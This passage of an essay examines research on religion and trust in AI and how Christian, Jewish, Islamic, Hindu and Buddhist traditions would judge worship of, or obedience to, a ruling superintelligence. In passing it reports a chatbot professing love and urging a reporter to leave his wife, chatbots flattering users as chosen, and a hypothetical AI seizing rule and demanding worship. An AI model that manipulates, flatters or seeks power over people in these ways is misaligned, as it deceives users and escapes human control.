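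The result is striking but fragile. The test of the overall pattern gave a p-value of 0.044, so differences at least this large would occur about once in 23 experiments even if the four phrases had the same effect. The test statistic printed beside it implies a much smaller p-value, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Most adults can read a word or two in a quarter of a second, so the participants may have known what they had seen, and the experiment may not have measured unconscious responses.

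Spatola and Urbanska themselves suggest that people may instead sort beings by whether they are "like me", which would group gods and AI together simply because neither is human. This would explain the clusters well but is less convincing for the second experiment, since being unlike humans does not obviously bring sanctuaries to mind.

Even a solid association between AI and religious words would not amount to belief. The word "devil" would probably also speed up the recognition of "church", though few churchgoers worship the devil. At most, these experiments measure how readily people connect AI with religious language, not whether they worship it. They help explain why people so easily use words like "oracle" when they talk about AI.

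### Thinking about God and taking AI's advice

A better-known set of experiments seemed to show that religion makes people more willing to follow AI. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in total. Participants who were prompted to think about God were more willing than the others to consider an AI's recommendation and relied less on a human's, in choices that ranged from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures.

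The researchers argued that thinking about God made people feel small, which reminded them that humans make mistakes and so weakened their preference for human advisers over AI. They also tested whether AI appealed to people because it is mysterious in the way God is, and found no support for that. Even if they were all correct, the results would show deference to AI that comes from doubting humans, not from seeing AI as a god.

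Karataş and Cutright's results may not be correct. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five experiments that the pair had run online, closely following the original procedures. (Don Moore, who led this team, is not the Moore who studied chatbot logs.) The effect was not statistically different from zero in any of the five. FORRT's replication database, in an entry named after the original paper, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, records the attempt as a failure and lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 among the results. A correlation of 0.03 is tiny. If half of all participants took the AI's advice, about 51.5% of those who had thought about God would have taken it, compared with 48.5% of the others.

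In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) argued that the effect depends on whether participants do the God task as asked and on what they already thought of AI. Both points are reasonable in principle. Participants who skip the task have not been prompted to think about God. Attitudes to AI also changed quickly after ChatGPT appeared, and an effect that existed among people wary of AI might disappear among people who use it daily.

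Each point creates a problem, however. People who take a task about God seriously are probably more religious than those who skip it, so counting only them undoes the random assignment that made the study an experiment. Any remaining difference could come from who they are. And if the effect depends on how people felt about AI before chatbots became common, we learn little from it about people now. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat the other three experiments and cannot say why the five failed. They conclude only that the evidence is less compelling than the original paper suggested.

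The remaining evidence is the original paper's data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, which Karataş and Cutright used to compare people's use of robo-advisors, programs that manage investments automatically. The pattern fit their theory. But religious and less religious people also differ in age, income and trust in banks, and such data cannot show that thinking about God made anyone choose a program. The effect is best treated as unproven for now.

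### Whether religious people are more open to AI

Two more recent papers study religious people without prompting them to think about God, and their findings seem to conflict. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, both recruited online and balanced by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Participants reported how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot, the last on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Those who practiced their religion more often also tended to ask chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The link remained after controlling for age, education, income and political views. Religious practice accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in how often people sought this advice.

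The main reason seems to be that religious people seek moral advice more often in general. Zheng and colleagues measured this habit by averaging how often people consulted 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious. In a model with several explanations, it accounted for about 70% of the link in the first study and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over a fifth in both. The researchers also tested whether religious people are more inclined to obey authority in general or to see chatbots as humanlike, but neither tendency made a difference once the other factors were in the model.

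This counts against the idea that people who are used to obeying a god transfer the habit to a machine. David DeSteno, a psychologist who co-wrote the paper, has written elsewhere that believers are more inclined to take a chatbot's words as divinely sanctioned, but the two studies did not ask participants whether they did so. They asked how often people sought advice, which people can do without following it.

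The correlations may also be too high. Participants rated how often they prayed, sought advice and used chatbots on the same seven-point scale. Some people favour the upper end of any scale, and that alone would make the answers correlate. The studies also cannot show what caused what, because participants answered all the questions in one sitting.

The other paper, *God or the Machine?* (2026), links religion to hostility toward AI. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious were more likely to see AI as a threat. The American study also examined possible reasons, including the belief that God made humans in his own image and an aversion to "playing God". The findings suggest that religious identity and moral discomfort about interfering with nature may partly explain the link.

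These results can all be true. A devout person may think building artificial minds is presumptuous and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother. Barna's respondents similarly combined trust and fear. Zheng and colleagues asked about a tool people use, whereas the other paper covered AI as a force in the world, and most people could answer differently on the two subjects without contradicting themselves.

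The findings still conflict on attitudes. In Zheng and colleagues' first study, participants who were more religious rated chatbots as better at giving moral advice, which runs opposite to the Chilean result. The samples also differed, and people who take paid surveys online probably know chatbots better than the average Chilean does. Asking one sample both sets of questions would show whether the same believers fear AI and consult it, or whether these are separate groups within religious communities.

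### Robot preachers and automation

Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues as evidence that robot preachers undermine religious commitment. Jackson's team questioned nearly 400 visitors to a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a humanoid robot called Mindar gives sermons. Those who had heard Mindar found the preacher less credible, and donated less to the temple, than those who had heard a human priest. The pattern was similar at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where about 240 people heard the same sermon from either a priest or a robot. In an online experiment, some 270 American Christians found a sermon less credible if they thought an AI had written it.

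The online participants doubted that an AI could think or feel as a human does. A congregation wants a preacher who believes the sermon and has made sacrifices for it, and a machine that recites a text has no beliefs and has sacrificed nothing. This is good evidence against using machines like these, which could not hold a real conversation, as clergy. It is much weaker evidence against machines as gods, because worshippers expect a god to have power rather than faith, and Mindar had no power.

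In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson and colleagues used four datasets covering more than three million people and found that religion had declined more where robots and AI were more common. The link appeared in comparisons of countries, metropolitan regions and individuals, and it held after they controlled for wealth and for other technologies such as electricity and telecommunications. Their explanation is that people have long turned to gods and clergy with problems beyond human ability, and automation makes more of those problems look solvable.

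Places with many robots differ from other places in many ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in either AI or science, in matching fields such as medicine. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction more than reading about science did, at least for the moment. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as less bound by the laws of nature than chemistry or biology is, so they also asked how strongly participants associated each field with those laws. They warn that associating a field with natural laws differs from thinking it is constrained by them. Their suspicion is still relevant to what counts as a god. Under Tuggy's definition, the only reason a superintelligence is not a deity is that the laws of nature wholly constrain it, so people who do not see AI that way would have less reason to deny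 that it is one.

People who lose faith in God do not necessarily put their faith in AI, however. A sailor with a reliable forecast may pray less often for calm seas without worshipping the forecast. Jackson and colleagues measured the decline of religious conviction, but not whether anything replaced it. Barna's finding that practising Christians use AI more than other Americans doesn't necessarily contradict theirs, because it comes from a single point in time. If automation weakens belief slowly, churchgoers who use AI heavily now could still lapse later, and only a study that followed the same people for years could find out.

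## Why established religions call AI worship idolatry

Almost two thirds of the practising Christians Barna surveyed worried that AI would begin to replace God. In November 2026, Vic Gundotra, a former Google executive who converted to Catholicism, also warned that AI could become an idol and said this keeps him up at night (The Christian Post, *Former Google exec warns AI could become idol*, 2026).

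Critics of idols usually rely on two arguments, which would fare very differently if somebody built a superintelligence.

### The argument from origin and the argument from impotence

The argument from origin is that worship belongs to the creator of everything, so nobody owes it to something people made. The prophet Isaiah describes a man who cuts down a tree, burns half of it to bake bread and roast meat, carves the other half into a god, and prays to it to save him.

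The argument from impotence is that worshipping idols is pointless because they can't do anything. Psalm 115 mocks statues that "have mouths but do not speak". Jeremiah compares idols to a scarecrow in a cucumber field, which can do neither harm nor good. In Isaiah, God challenges the idols to prove they are gods by announcing what will happen next, or by doing anything at all.

A superintelligence could meet much of that challenge by speaking, forecasting events, curing diseases and, if it ruled, punishing people. Anyone who rejected idols only because they were useless would have to reconsider. The argument from origin would still apply, because a more capable AI is still something people made. *Image and Artifact*, a Christian statement on AI, places machines "at two removes from the Creator" because creatures make them. By that reasoning, an AI designed by another AI would be even further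 from God, at three removes.

A weaker version of the argument from origin appears in the Book of Wisdom, which Catholics and Orthodox Christians count as scripture. It says that a craftsman is better than the idols he worships because he has been alive and they never have. But people often make things that outdo them, and if a superintelligence were conscious, it would be hard to insist that its engineers were superior to it. The stronger version avoids this comparison by reserving worship for the uncreated source of everything. That rules out worshipping the sun, angels and kings as well as machines, but it persuades only people who believe in such a source.

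Biblical writers considered idols that seemed to work. Deuteronomy warns Israel not to follow a prophet who recommends other gods, even if the sign he predicted comes true. In the Book of Numbers, Moses makes a bronze serpent on God's instructions, and people with snakebites recover when they look at it. Centuries later King Hezekiah smashes it despite its record of healing, because people have begun burning incense to it. By the same reasoning, worshipping a ruling AI would be idolatry even if it had cured cancer.

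### The Vatican's two texts

Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova*, a note by two Vatican departments on artificial and human intelligence, in January 2025. It observes that as society loses touch with the transcendent, some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning. It argues that substituting AI for God is idolatry because humans made AI, and cites the golden calf, which the Israelites made while Moses was away on Mount Sinai.

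Psalm 115 mocks idols because they cannot speak. The note warns that AI may be "even more seductive than traditional idols" because it can speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so". It still argues, as the psalm does of idols, that AI's powers are limited. It calls AI fallible, and "a pale reflection of humanity", because human minds design it, human writing trains it and human labour keeps it running.

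Those observations describe the AI of early 2025 and could become outdated as the technology improves. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments would reflect humanity less, and its mistakes could become too rare for most people to notice. A footnote partly anticipates this by stating that even a general AI that appeared truly intelligent would still be "functional", meaning that it would perform the tasks of a mind without being one. Philosophers disagree about whether that is true, and no experiment can yet settle it. But the case against worship doesn't depend on the footnote, since Catholics also refuse to worship emperors and saints, who undoubtedly have minds.

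The note claims that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". This fits today's chatbots fairly well, since someone who prays to one gets a reply drawn from other people's writing and shaped by a company's training. It fits a ruling AI less well, because a ruler with its own plans would be more than a reflection of its makers. The warning about enslavement would fit a ruling AI better, and people who don't believe in God can share it.

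Pope Leo XIV then wrote about AI in an encyclical, which has more authority than a note from two Vatican departments. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers during the industrial revolution. Leo XIV denies that AI has a conscience and that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. He also contrasts God's grace with attempts to make humans divine through technology.

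In Catholic teaching, conscience is a person's own judgement about whether an act is right, and the person answers to God for it. Someone who let an AI make all their moral decisions would be handing them to something that cannot answer for them. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who wrote that it is unworthy of people to transfer responsibility to a machine. Leo could accept that an AI might give better moral advice than most people's consciences do, since the person would still have to decide whether to follow it. If an AI ruled, though, people might have few moral decisions left to make.

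Leo denies that technical power confers a right to govern, and this matters most for an AI that rules. Levandowski expected humans to hand over the planet because a superintelligence would look after it better. Leo rejects that inference, as would many people without any religion. A brilliant surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much good the operation would do. But this argument shows only that a ruling AI might be illegitimate. Obeying it would not necessarily be idolatry, since Christians have obeyed and paid taxes to many rulers with a poor claim to power.

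Leo's contrast between grace and technology is directed more at transhumanists than at AI worshippers. If theosis comes only as God's gift, an AI that abolished ageing would greatly lengthen people's lives without bringing them closer to God, so a Catholic could be grateful for the treatment and still deny that it was salvation.

### Evangelical statements

Evangelical Protestants have no pope, so they set out shared positions in statements and resolutions. When a group of them launched a statement on AI in 2019, the ethicist Jason Thacker warned that people who don't think about what they are creating will "worship the creation rather than the creator". Baptist Standard's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence* reports that he compared modern technology to the golden calf, though the article mistakenly attributes the calf to the Egyptians instead of the Israelites.

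In 2023, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI that called for "the utmost care and discernment" and affirmed that "God alone has the power to create life", according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. None of the eleven resolutions it adopted in June 2026 was about AI. The closest one allows digital tools as an aid to ministry but denies that they can replace pastors or a congregation that meets in person, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). Southern Baptists that summer seem to have been more concerned about people watching services online instead of attending church than about people worshipping AI.

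*Image and Artifact* is much more detailed, with 24 articles that each affirm one thing and deny another. The article on idolatry denies that a machine may receive "the trust, the devotion, the fear, or the hope that belong to God". Because this includes fear, it would condemn someone who prayed to an AI only to avoid punishment, as well as someone who adored it.

Including trust makes it harder to separate idolatry from ordinary use. The statement welcomes AI in medicine and scholarship, so it must allow people to trust a diagnosis. Another article condemns giving AI "the trust, the finality, and the submission" that people owe only to God. A patient who accepts an AI's diagnosis is still using a tool if she would change her mind when her symptoms did not fit. If she would never overrule the AI, she has given it finality, which by this standard can be idolatry even if she feels no awe.

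If an AI ruled, nobody could overrule its decisions, even if they wanted to. The statement can hardly mean that this would make everyone an idolater, any more than prisoners worship their guards. Idolatry would depend on whether people thought the AI's decisions were beyond question.

### AI in end-times preaching

Some American pastors also see AI in biblical prophecy. The Book of Revelation describes a seven-headed beast that rises from the sea. Many Christians identify it with the Antichrist, who they believe will rule the world until Jesus defeats him. A second beast persuades people to worship the first and make an image of it. The image speaks and has everyone who refuses to worship it killed.

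Greg Laurie, who leads a Californian megachurch, quotes this passage in *Is AI the Antichrist?* (2026). He doesn't think AI is the Antichrist, because he expects the Antichrist to be a man, but he finds a speaking image much easier to imagine now that AI and robots exist. *Por que algumas pessoas acreditam que a IA é um Anticristo* (2026), Correio Braziliense's Portuguese version of a BBC report, describes some preachers who identify AI with the second beast and others who identify it with the Antichrist himself.

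Smaller churches are hearing the same message. Joseph Hutchinson, a pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) reports that he preached the sermon because members kept asking him about AI. He said it worried them more than wars, the economy or anything else he had heard about in roughly fifty years of preaching.

The potential audience for such sermons is large. In a 2022 Pew survey, about 40% of American adults and 47% of American Christians said they believed humanity was living in the end times, according to Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zeka 'kıyamet' senaryolarına dahil edildi*. The survey didn't ask about AI, so it doesn't show how many people connect AI with the end times.

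The British New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, a former bishop of Durham, called the identity of the Antichrist "a very American question", according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026). His own objection to AI is that Genesis gives humans responsibility for God's world, so if an AI offered to do everything for them, he would want to say no. This objection would apply to a ruling AI even if nobody worshipped it, because people would have given up a task God had assigned to them.

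Earlier end-times warnings have a poor record. A writer for The Gospel Coalition, born in 1969, remembers checking grocery barcodes for a hidden 666 and seeing church charts that matched Soviet troop movements to the Book of Ezekiel. The religion scholar Jeffrey Pugh's grandmother believed President Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist. Michael Christensen, who also grew up with end-times sermons, recalls that many people had set this kind of speculation aside by 2000.

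The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who studies AI, told the BBC that end-times talk flourishes in periods of rapid change because it assures people that the upheaval is part of God's plan. Her explanation and the failed predictions are good reasons to doubt that Revelation forecasts AI. The case against worshipping a machine doesn't depend on that forecast, and the Vatican cites the same verse about the speaking image only as a comparison.

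The sermons could still influence what believers do. People who expect a tyrant to demand worship would probably recognise one and resist. But they might mistake a digital identity card for the mark of the beast, and fail to notice an AI that demanded nothing while people gradually came to consult it about everything. Laurie sees part of this problem, pointing out that "antichrist" can also mean "instead of Christ". He uses AI himself, but he counts asking a machine what is good and evil as a deception.

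### Jewish law and the golem

Jewish law calls idolatry *avodah zarah*, "foreign worship", and defines it largely by what people do. The Mishnah, a law code from around the year 200, forbids acts such as sacrificing or burning incense to an idol, bowing down to it, and telling it "you are my god". Kissing or washing an idol is a lesser offense. A person who typed "you are my god" to a chatbot and meant it would seem to commit the more serious one.

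The rabbis thought that even useful things could be idols. In the Mishnah, people in Rome ask Jewish elders why God doesn't destroy idols if he hates them. The elders answer that people also worship the sun and the moon, and God will not destroy his world because of fools. An AI that kept the power grid running would be useful like the sun, and by the same reasoning, worshipping it would be just as wrong.

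The twelfth-century philosopher and jurist Maimonides thought idolatry began with a plausible mistake. People reasoned that God had honoured the stars by setting them in heaven, so he must want humans to honour them too, as a king wants people to respect his ministers. In his account, leaders later claimed that the stars had given them instructions, and eventually most people forgot God. Something similar could happen with an AI that believers first welcomed as God's gift.

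Jewish stories about the golem are about making an artificial man. In the Talmud, a rabbi called Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man doesn't answer him, Zeira recognises that he is artificial and tells him to return to dust. A chatbot would easily pass Zeira's test. *Image and Artifact* notes that the best-known golem tale, about Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, is mostly a nineteenth-century literary creation.

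Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, retold a medieval version of the golem legend that is closer to AI worship. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with the words "God is truth" on his forehead. The man scrapes off one Hebrew letter, leaving "God is dead". Jeremiah is horrified, and the man tells him a parable about an architect who taught two pupils his craft. The pupils set up their own business and charged less, and people began to honour them instead of the architect. The man warns that once people see that humans can create a man, they will say there is no God except Jeremiah and his son. He then tells Jeremiah how to unmake him.

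In this story, people are in danger of worshipping the golem's makers, and the golem objects. Its author, much like the Vatican, thought that devotion to an artificial mind honours humans. If the parable applies to AI, the idols would be the founders of AI companies.

### The Islamic ban on associating partners with God

The gravest sin in Islam is *shirk*, which means giving anything a share in what belongs to God alone. According to the Qur'an, God may forgive any sin except this one. Muslim scholars usually take the exception to apply to people who die without repenting.

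The Qur'an contains both arguments against idols, that people made them and that they are powerless. Abraham asks his people how they can worship things they have carved themselves, when God created them and everything they make. After smashing their statues, he tells them to ask the idols who did it, and they admit that the idols cannot speak. The Qur'an's golden calf lows, but its worshippers should have noticed that it could not answer, harm or help them. Even if the calf had held a conversation and cured the sick, Abraham's objection to worshipping things people have made would still have applied.

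Some Muslim texts count obedience as a kind of worship. One verse of the Qur'an accuses Jews and Christians of taking their rabbis and monks as lords. In a report collected by the ninth-century scholar al-Tirmidhi, Adi ibn Hatim, a convert from Christianity, protests that people had not worshipped their clergy. Muhammad replies that they worshipped the clergy by following them when they permitted what God had forbidden or forbade what God had permitted.

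Scholars have questioned how reliably this report was passed down, and Muslims disagree about how far to apply it. Some modern Islamists have used the idea to condemn all human legislation, a position most scholars reject. Even on a moderate reading, Muslims who accepted a ruling AI's new rules about right and wrong over God's law would be giving it a share in God's authority without praying to it, though they could still follow its traffic rules.

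### Hindu and Buddhist positions

Hindus who worship with images have no general objection to praying before a man-made object. When priests consecrate a temple statue, they ask the deity to be present in it, and worshippers address the deity. Some Hindu reformers have rejected images, but most Hindus who use them would say that Isaiah's story about the log does not describe their worship.

In *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practising Hindus in Bangladesh about AI. Some welcomed it. A 29-year-old man said that meditation requires a clear mental picture of one's chosen deity, and that AI lets people who can't paint create one. Another man is not supposed to touch certain scriptures because he is not a Brahmin, a member of the priestly caste, so he asks an AI what they contain. He called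 this "a loophole".

The interviewees objected more strongly when an AI seemed to be the deity. The man who valued AI pictures thought that people encounter a god only after years of discipline and devotion, so an app that claims to let Krishna answer questions "borders on blasphemy". Another used to laugh at invented quotations from the Bhagavad Gita, but felt uncomfortable laughing at an AI video of Krishna speaking them, because it felt like laughing at the god. A third pointed out that Krishna guides the warrior Arjuna in the Gita after knowing him through many lives, and that no chatbot knows its users in that way.

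For the 15 participants in the study by Das and colleagues, a manufactured encounter lacks the preparation and relationship that make a real one sacred. None of them complained that AI is man-made. Their objection would apply however capable AI became. A perfect imitation of Krishna might even be worse, because more people would mistake it for him. Das and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, and 15 people cannot represent Bangladesh's 13 million Hindus.

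A Buddhist temple in Kyoto has a robot preacher, Mindar, in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. A bodhisattva seeks enlightenment in order to help others, and Kannon traditionally appears in whatever form a person needs. When the temple introduced Mindar in 2019, its steward, Tensho Goto, told reporters that Buddhism is about following the Buddha's path, not believing in a god, so it didn't matter whether a machine, a piece of scrap metal or a tree represented it.

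Buddhist scriptures also contain a warning about powerful beings. Their many gods live very long lives but eventually die and are reborn like everyone else. In one early text, the god Brahma appears in a newly forming world before any other beings. He concludes that he created the others, and they believe him because he was there first. In another, a monk asks Brahma a hard question about the elements. Brahma boasts repeatedly, then takes the monk aside and admits that he doesn't know the answer but didn't want the other gods to find out.

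A Buddhist could therefore accept that a superintelligence was a god and still see little reason to rely on it for what matters most. It might provide health, safety and very long lives, but Buddhists seek freedom from craving and rebirth, which they believe no god can give them. They would object to AI worship as a distraction, which is a much milder charge than that of a crime against the creator.

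### Replies to the charge

Transhumanists can reply that religions routinely honour man-made objects. Orthodox Christians kiss icons, Jews stand when the Torah scroll passes, and Muslims on pilgrimage circle the Kaaba. If reverence for an icon can be holy, they can argue, reverence for a machine that heals the sick might be too.

During a long Christian dispute over icons, the Second Council of Nicaea (787) distinguished the honour due to images from the worship due to God alone, and taught that honour given to an image passes to the person it shows. Jews likewise honour the Torah scroll for the words in it, and Muslims face the Kaaba when they pray but direct their prayers to God. The comparison with AI worship is fairly weak, because it is unclear whom an AI would be an image of. Someone who believed that a cosmic mind spoke through a chatbot could say that it represented that mind. For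 everyone else, the only plausible answer is humanity, which raises the Vatican's complaint again. Maimonides would add that people who honour an object as a way of honouring something else often end up honouring the object itself.

Sceptics object more simply that calling AI worship idolatry persuades only believers. Someone who thinks there is no God cannot accept that AI is taking his place. Sceptics can also turn the Vatican's claim that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity against it. In 1841 the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach argued that God is a projection of human qualities, so people who worship God are worshipping humanity too. If he was right, every god is a human product, as AI is, but AI exists. A Christian would answer that God made humans, which Feuerbach denied.

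This objection succeeds against the argument from origin, which depends on a creator. But an atheist can still agree with the religious critics that competence gives no right to rule, that people should not treat any adviser as beyond question, and that humanity could become dependent on something it made.

The religious objections could also become less persuasive to believers. AP's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* (2025) quotes a prominent AI figure who predicts that "religion will be in trouble if we create other beings" that can think for themselves. Such beings might challenge the belief that only humans bear God's image, but they would not affect the ban on worshipping created beings.

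End-times arguments reach an even narrower audience. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *a website you can share with christians to get them on board*, a Catholic who grew up evangelical wrote that hearing about the dangers of AI this way would have made them take those dangers less seriously. The commenter added that a bot claiming to be Jesus proves nothing, since any human can already make the same claim.

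### What believers might do under a ruling AI

Idolatry concerns worship, and most religions let believers obey rulers who do not share their faith in ordinary matters. Jeremiah told Jewish exiles in Babylon to seek the good of the city that had conquered them, and Paul told Christians to pay their taxes. A ruling AI that wanted only civil obedience would therefore give most believers no religious reason to rebel. They could also accept its food. Paul let Christians eat meat offered to idols if this did not trouble another believer's conscience, partly because "an idol is nothing". He might have been stricter about an idol that could act, as an AI can.

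If an AI demanded worship, each tradition would have rules or examples to follow. In the Talmud, the rabbis rule that a Jew must accept death rather than commit idolatry, although Rabbi Ishmael would let someone worship an idol in private to save their life. The rabbis also disagree about a person who bows to an idol out of love or fear without accepting it as a god. Abaye holds that person fully liable, while Rava considers the act a lesser offence, though still forbidden.

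Islam makes more room for outward compliance. The Qur'an excuses people who deny their faith under compulsion while their hearts remain firm. Muslim tradition connects the verse with Ammar ibn Yasir, whom Muhammad reassured after torturers made him praise their idols. It also honours Bilal, who repeated that God is one while his owner pinned him under a heavy rock. If a ruling AI forced people to worship it, many Muslims could comply outwardly, as Ammar did.

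Christians have mostly honoured those who refuse to commit idolatry, but under pressure many have complied or found a way around refusing. In about 250 the Roman emperor Decius ordered people throughout the empire to sacrifice to the gods and obtain a certificate proving they had. Some Christians died for refusing. Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, complained that most of his flock had given in at once, and others bribed officials for a certificate without sacrificing. Under the Nazis, by contrast, officials offered imprisoned Jehovah's Witnesses release if they renounced their faith, and very few did. The Witnesses were a small group that already demanded a lot of its members, so they are probably a better guide to how committed minorities would behave than to how large churches would.

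Believers can also decide that the act in question isn't worship. In the 1930s Japan required its subjects, including those in Korea, to bow at Shinto shrines. The Vatican ruled in 1936 that Catholics could take part because the ceremonies were patriotic, not religious. In 1938, with police in the room, the Korean Presbyterian assembly declared much the same. Some Korean Christians still refused to bow, and dozens died in prison, including the pastor Ju Gi-cheol.

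An AI that wanted devotion from believers would do better to copy the Japanese authorities than Decius, by describing its ceremonies as civic gratitude and leaving churches, mosques and temples open. Some clergy would approve, and believers would disagree over whether those clergy had betrayed them. Hindus and Buddhists might disagree less, since many could honour the AI as a minor power without giving up anything they already worship.

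Calling AI worship idolatry protects believers least if the AI never asks to be worshipped. In the Book of Exodus, the Israelites make the golden calf without being ordered to. They ask for a god to lead them because Moses has been gone too long.

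## Whether people would revere an AI that ruled them

The people who now revere AI took up their devotion freely, as the Israelites did when they asked for the golden calf, so their example may not show how people would respond to an AI that ruled them. Some of them revere systems that can do little more than talk. A ruling AI would be far more capable, would shape everyone's life and would be impossible to ignore, which might suggest that many more people would revere it, perhaps nearly everyone.

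### Devotees and subjects

People who revere AI today are a small, self-selected group, so we can learn little from them about whether most people would revere an AI that ruled them. If one user in two thousand reveres a chatbot, the other 1,999 have the same access and do not, and a ruling AI would govern all of them.

The AIs that people revere today are also imaginary or weak. Theta Noir's MENA does not exist, and chatbots have no power to deny anyone a house. Greater power might well inspire more awe, but it would also create grievances. Flattery seems to explain much of the devotion to chatbots, which can tell every user that they are chosen. A ruling AI could do that too, but it could not give the same house to two families, and the family it refused would know the AI was responsible.

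Someone who tires of Robotheism can close the browser, so those who stay are probably sincere. But nobody could leave the territory of an AI with decisive power over the world, so sincere worshippers would live alongside people who were pretending, and the two groups might behave identically.

The case of Haile Selassie, emperor of Ethiopia until 1974, shows that a ruler can be revered most by people he does not rule. Rastafarians in Jamaica began to worship him as God in the 1930s, though he had never governed them. His own subjects had been taught to honour him as an emperor chosen by God, but the Ethiopian church did not worship him as God, and Ethiopian soldiers deposed him. Rastafarians, who had never paid his taxes or lived through the famine that helped to bring him down, went on worshipping him after his death.

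### McArthur's list of godlike traits

The philosopher Neil McArthur thinks that AI is unusually well suited to worship because chatbots share five traits with gods and prophets (*AI Worship as a New Form of Religion*, 2023). They seem to know almost everything, and they produce poems, music and pictures almost instantly. They feel no pain, hunger or sexual desire. They offer guidance to anyone who asks, and they are immortal. He argues that these traits inspire awe, which underlies much religious experience. Once people believe that a chatbot is conscious and cleverer than most humans, he thinks it is "a short step" to believing that it is a higher being and deserves worship.

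McArthur wrote in March 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted him to leave his wife. Chatbots learn from religious texts as well as romantic ones, so McArthur expected that some would ask for worship. He also predicted that believers would gather online without priests, and that everyone would be a prophet because everyone could talk to the god. They would quarrel over doctrine because different chatbots would give different answers. These predictions fit the Flamebearers, who appeared on Reddit two years later, quite well.

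His estimate of their numbers is much less certain. He calculated that if a billion people used chatbots and 0.05% of them thought AI deserved worship, AI religions would have 500,000 followers, about as many as Scientology by his count. More than a billion people now use AI, but he chose the 0.05% as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share.

Awe also seems less likely to lead to worship than he suggests. As an example of awe, he quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who called a story that ChatGPT wrote according to Kurt Vonnegut's rules for fiction "flatly amazing". Thompson did not go on to worship ChatGPT, and people feel awe at eclipses and cathedrals without worshipping them. Awe at a new machine also wears off, and a chatbot that can write a short story no longer astonishes many people.

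Some of the five traits would fit a ruling AI less well than a chatbot. A ruling AI would not seem free of needs, because it would require land, energy and computers, possibly ones its subjects wanted. Much of its guidance would come as decisions people had not asked for. Immortality would fit it better, since it might outlast everyone alive, whereas OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. None of the five traits is power over other people, though, so McArthur's argument explains why somebody might choose to worship a chatbot but is little help in predicting how people would feel toward a ruler.

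He also thinks society should welcome these religions as a new source of comfort and meaning, and writes in a shorter version for The Conversation that "we should celebrate the arrival of AI worship". He recognises that a company could exploit believers by having its chatbot ask for their data or their votes, and wants governments to prevent this. His case for tolerance is reasonable where worshippers can leave and a government can restrain the company, but people ruled by an AI would have neither protection.

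### Uyar's loop from trust to obedience

Uyar describes an AI ruler that gains authority through a loop. The AI solves a terrible problem, such as a pandemic or a famine, so people trust it more and give it more authority, which it uses to solve more problems. Eventually people believe it cannot be wrong, and accept even an order to kill a hundred named people, telling themselves, "If it decided this way, it knows something."

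His model for this trust is the pocket calculator. Nobody checks its multiplication by hand, even if it cost a dollar and has no maker's name on it. But people trust calculators because anyone can check them and because arithmetic, unlike many government decisions, involves no conflict of interests. Nobody can look up how much an old person's comfort should count against a young person's schooling, so people could reject an AI's choices even if it were right about every fact. The loop works only if people who come to trust an AI on checkable questions also trust it on uncheckable ones. Trust does sometimes carry over like this, as when people take political advice from film stars, but it is far from automatic.

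Uyar also predicts that people will be devoted to a "feeding god" and will stop questioning it. One of his examples is Joseph, who in the Book of Genesis stores grain and saves Egypt from seven years of famine. The rest of that story suggests that people would be grateful and obedient without being worshippers. The hungry Egyptians give Pharaoh their livestock, their land and finally their freedom in exchange for grain, and they thank Joseph for saving their lives, but they do not worship him.

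Gratitude also tends to fade. In much of the world, governments, farmers and scientists have ended famine, and people born since then mostly take food for granted. People might stay grateful to a ruling AI for longer than they do for infrastructure such as sewers, because they could talk to it. But their grandchildren would not remember the hunger it had ended.

Many Russian peasants could revere the tsar while hating his government because they believed that he was good and would help them if only his officials told him the truth. If an AI made every important decision itself, people would have to blame it for each bad outcome or excuse it, as some believers excuse God. But Uyar expects technical experts to stand between the AI and the public. People might then blame the experts, as the peasants blamed the tsar's officials, and decide that the AI had been right but the experts had misunderstood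 it.

Even if every step of the loop worked, the result would be extreme deference, which people can show without reverence. Uyar writes that his comparison with gods is "not about worship" and concerns the AI's influence on society.

### Polls on letting AI decide

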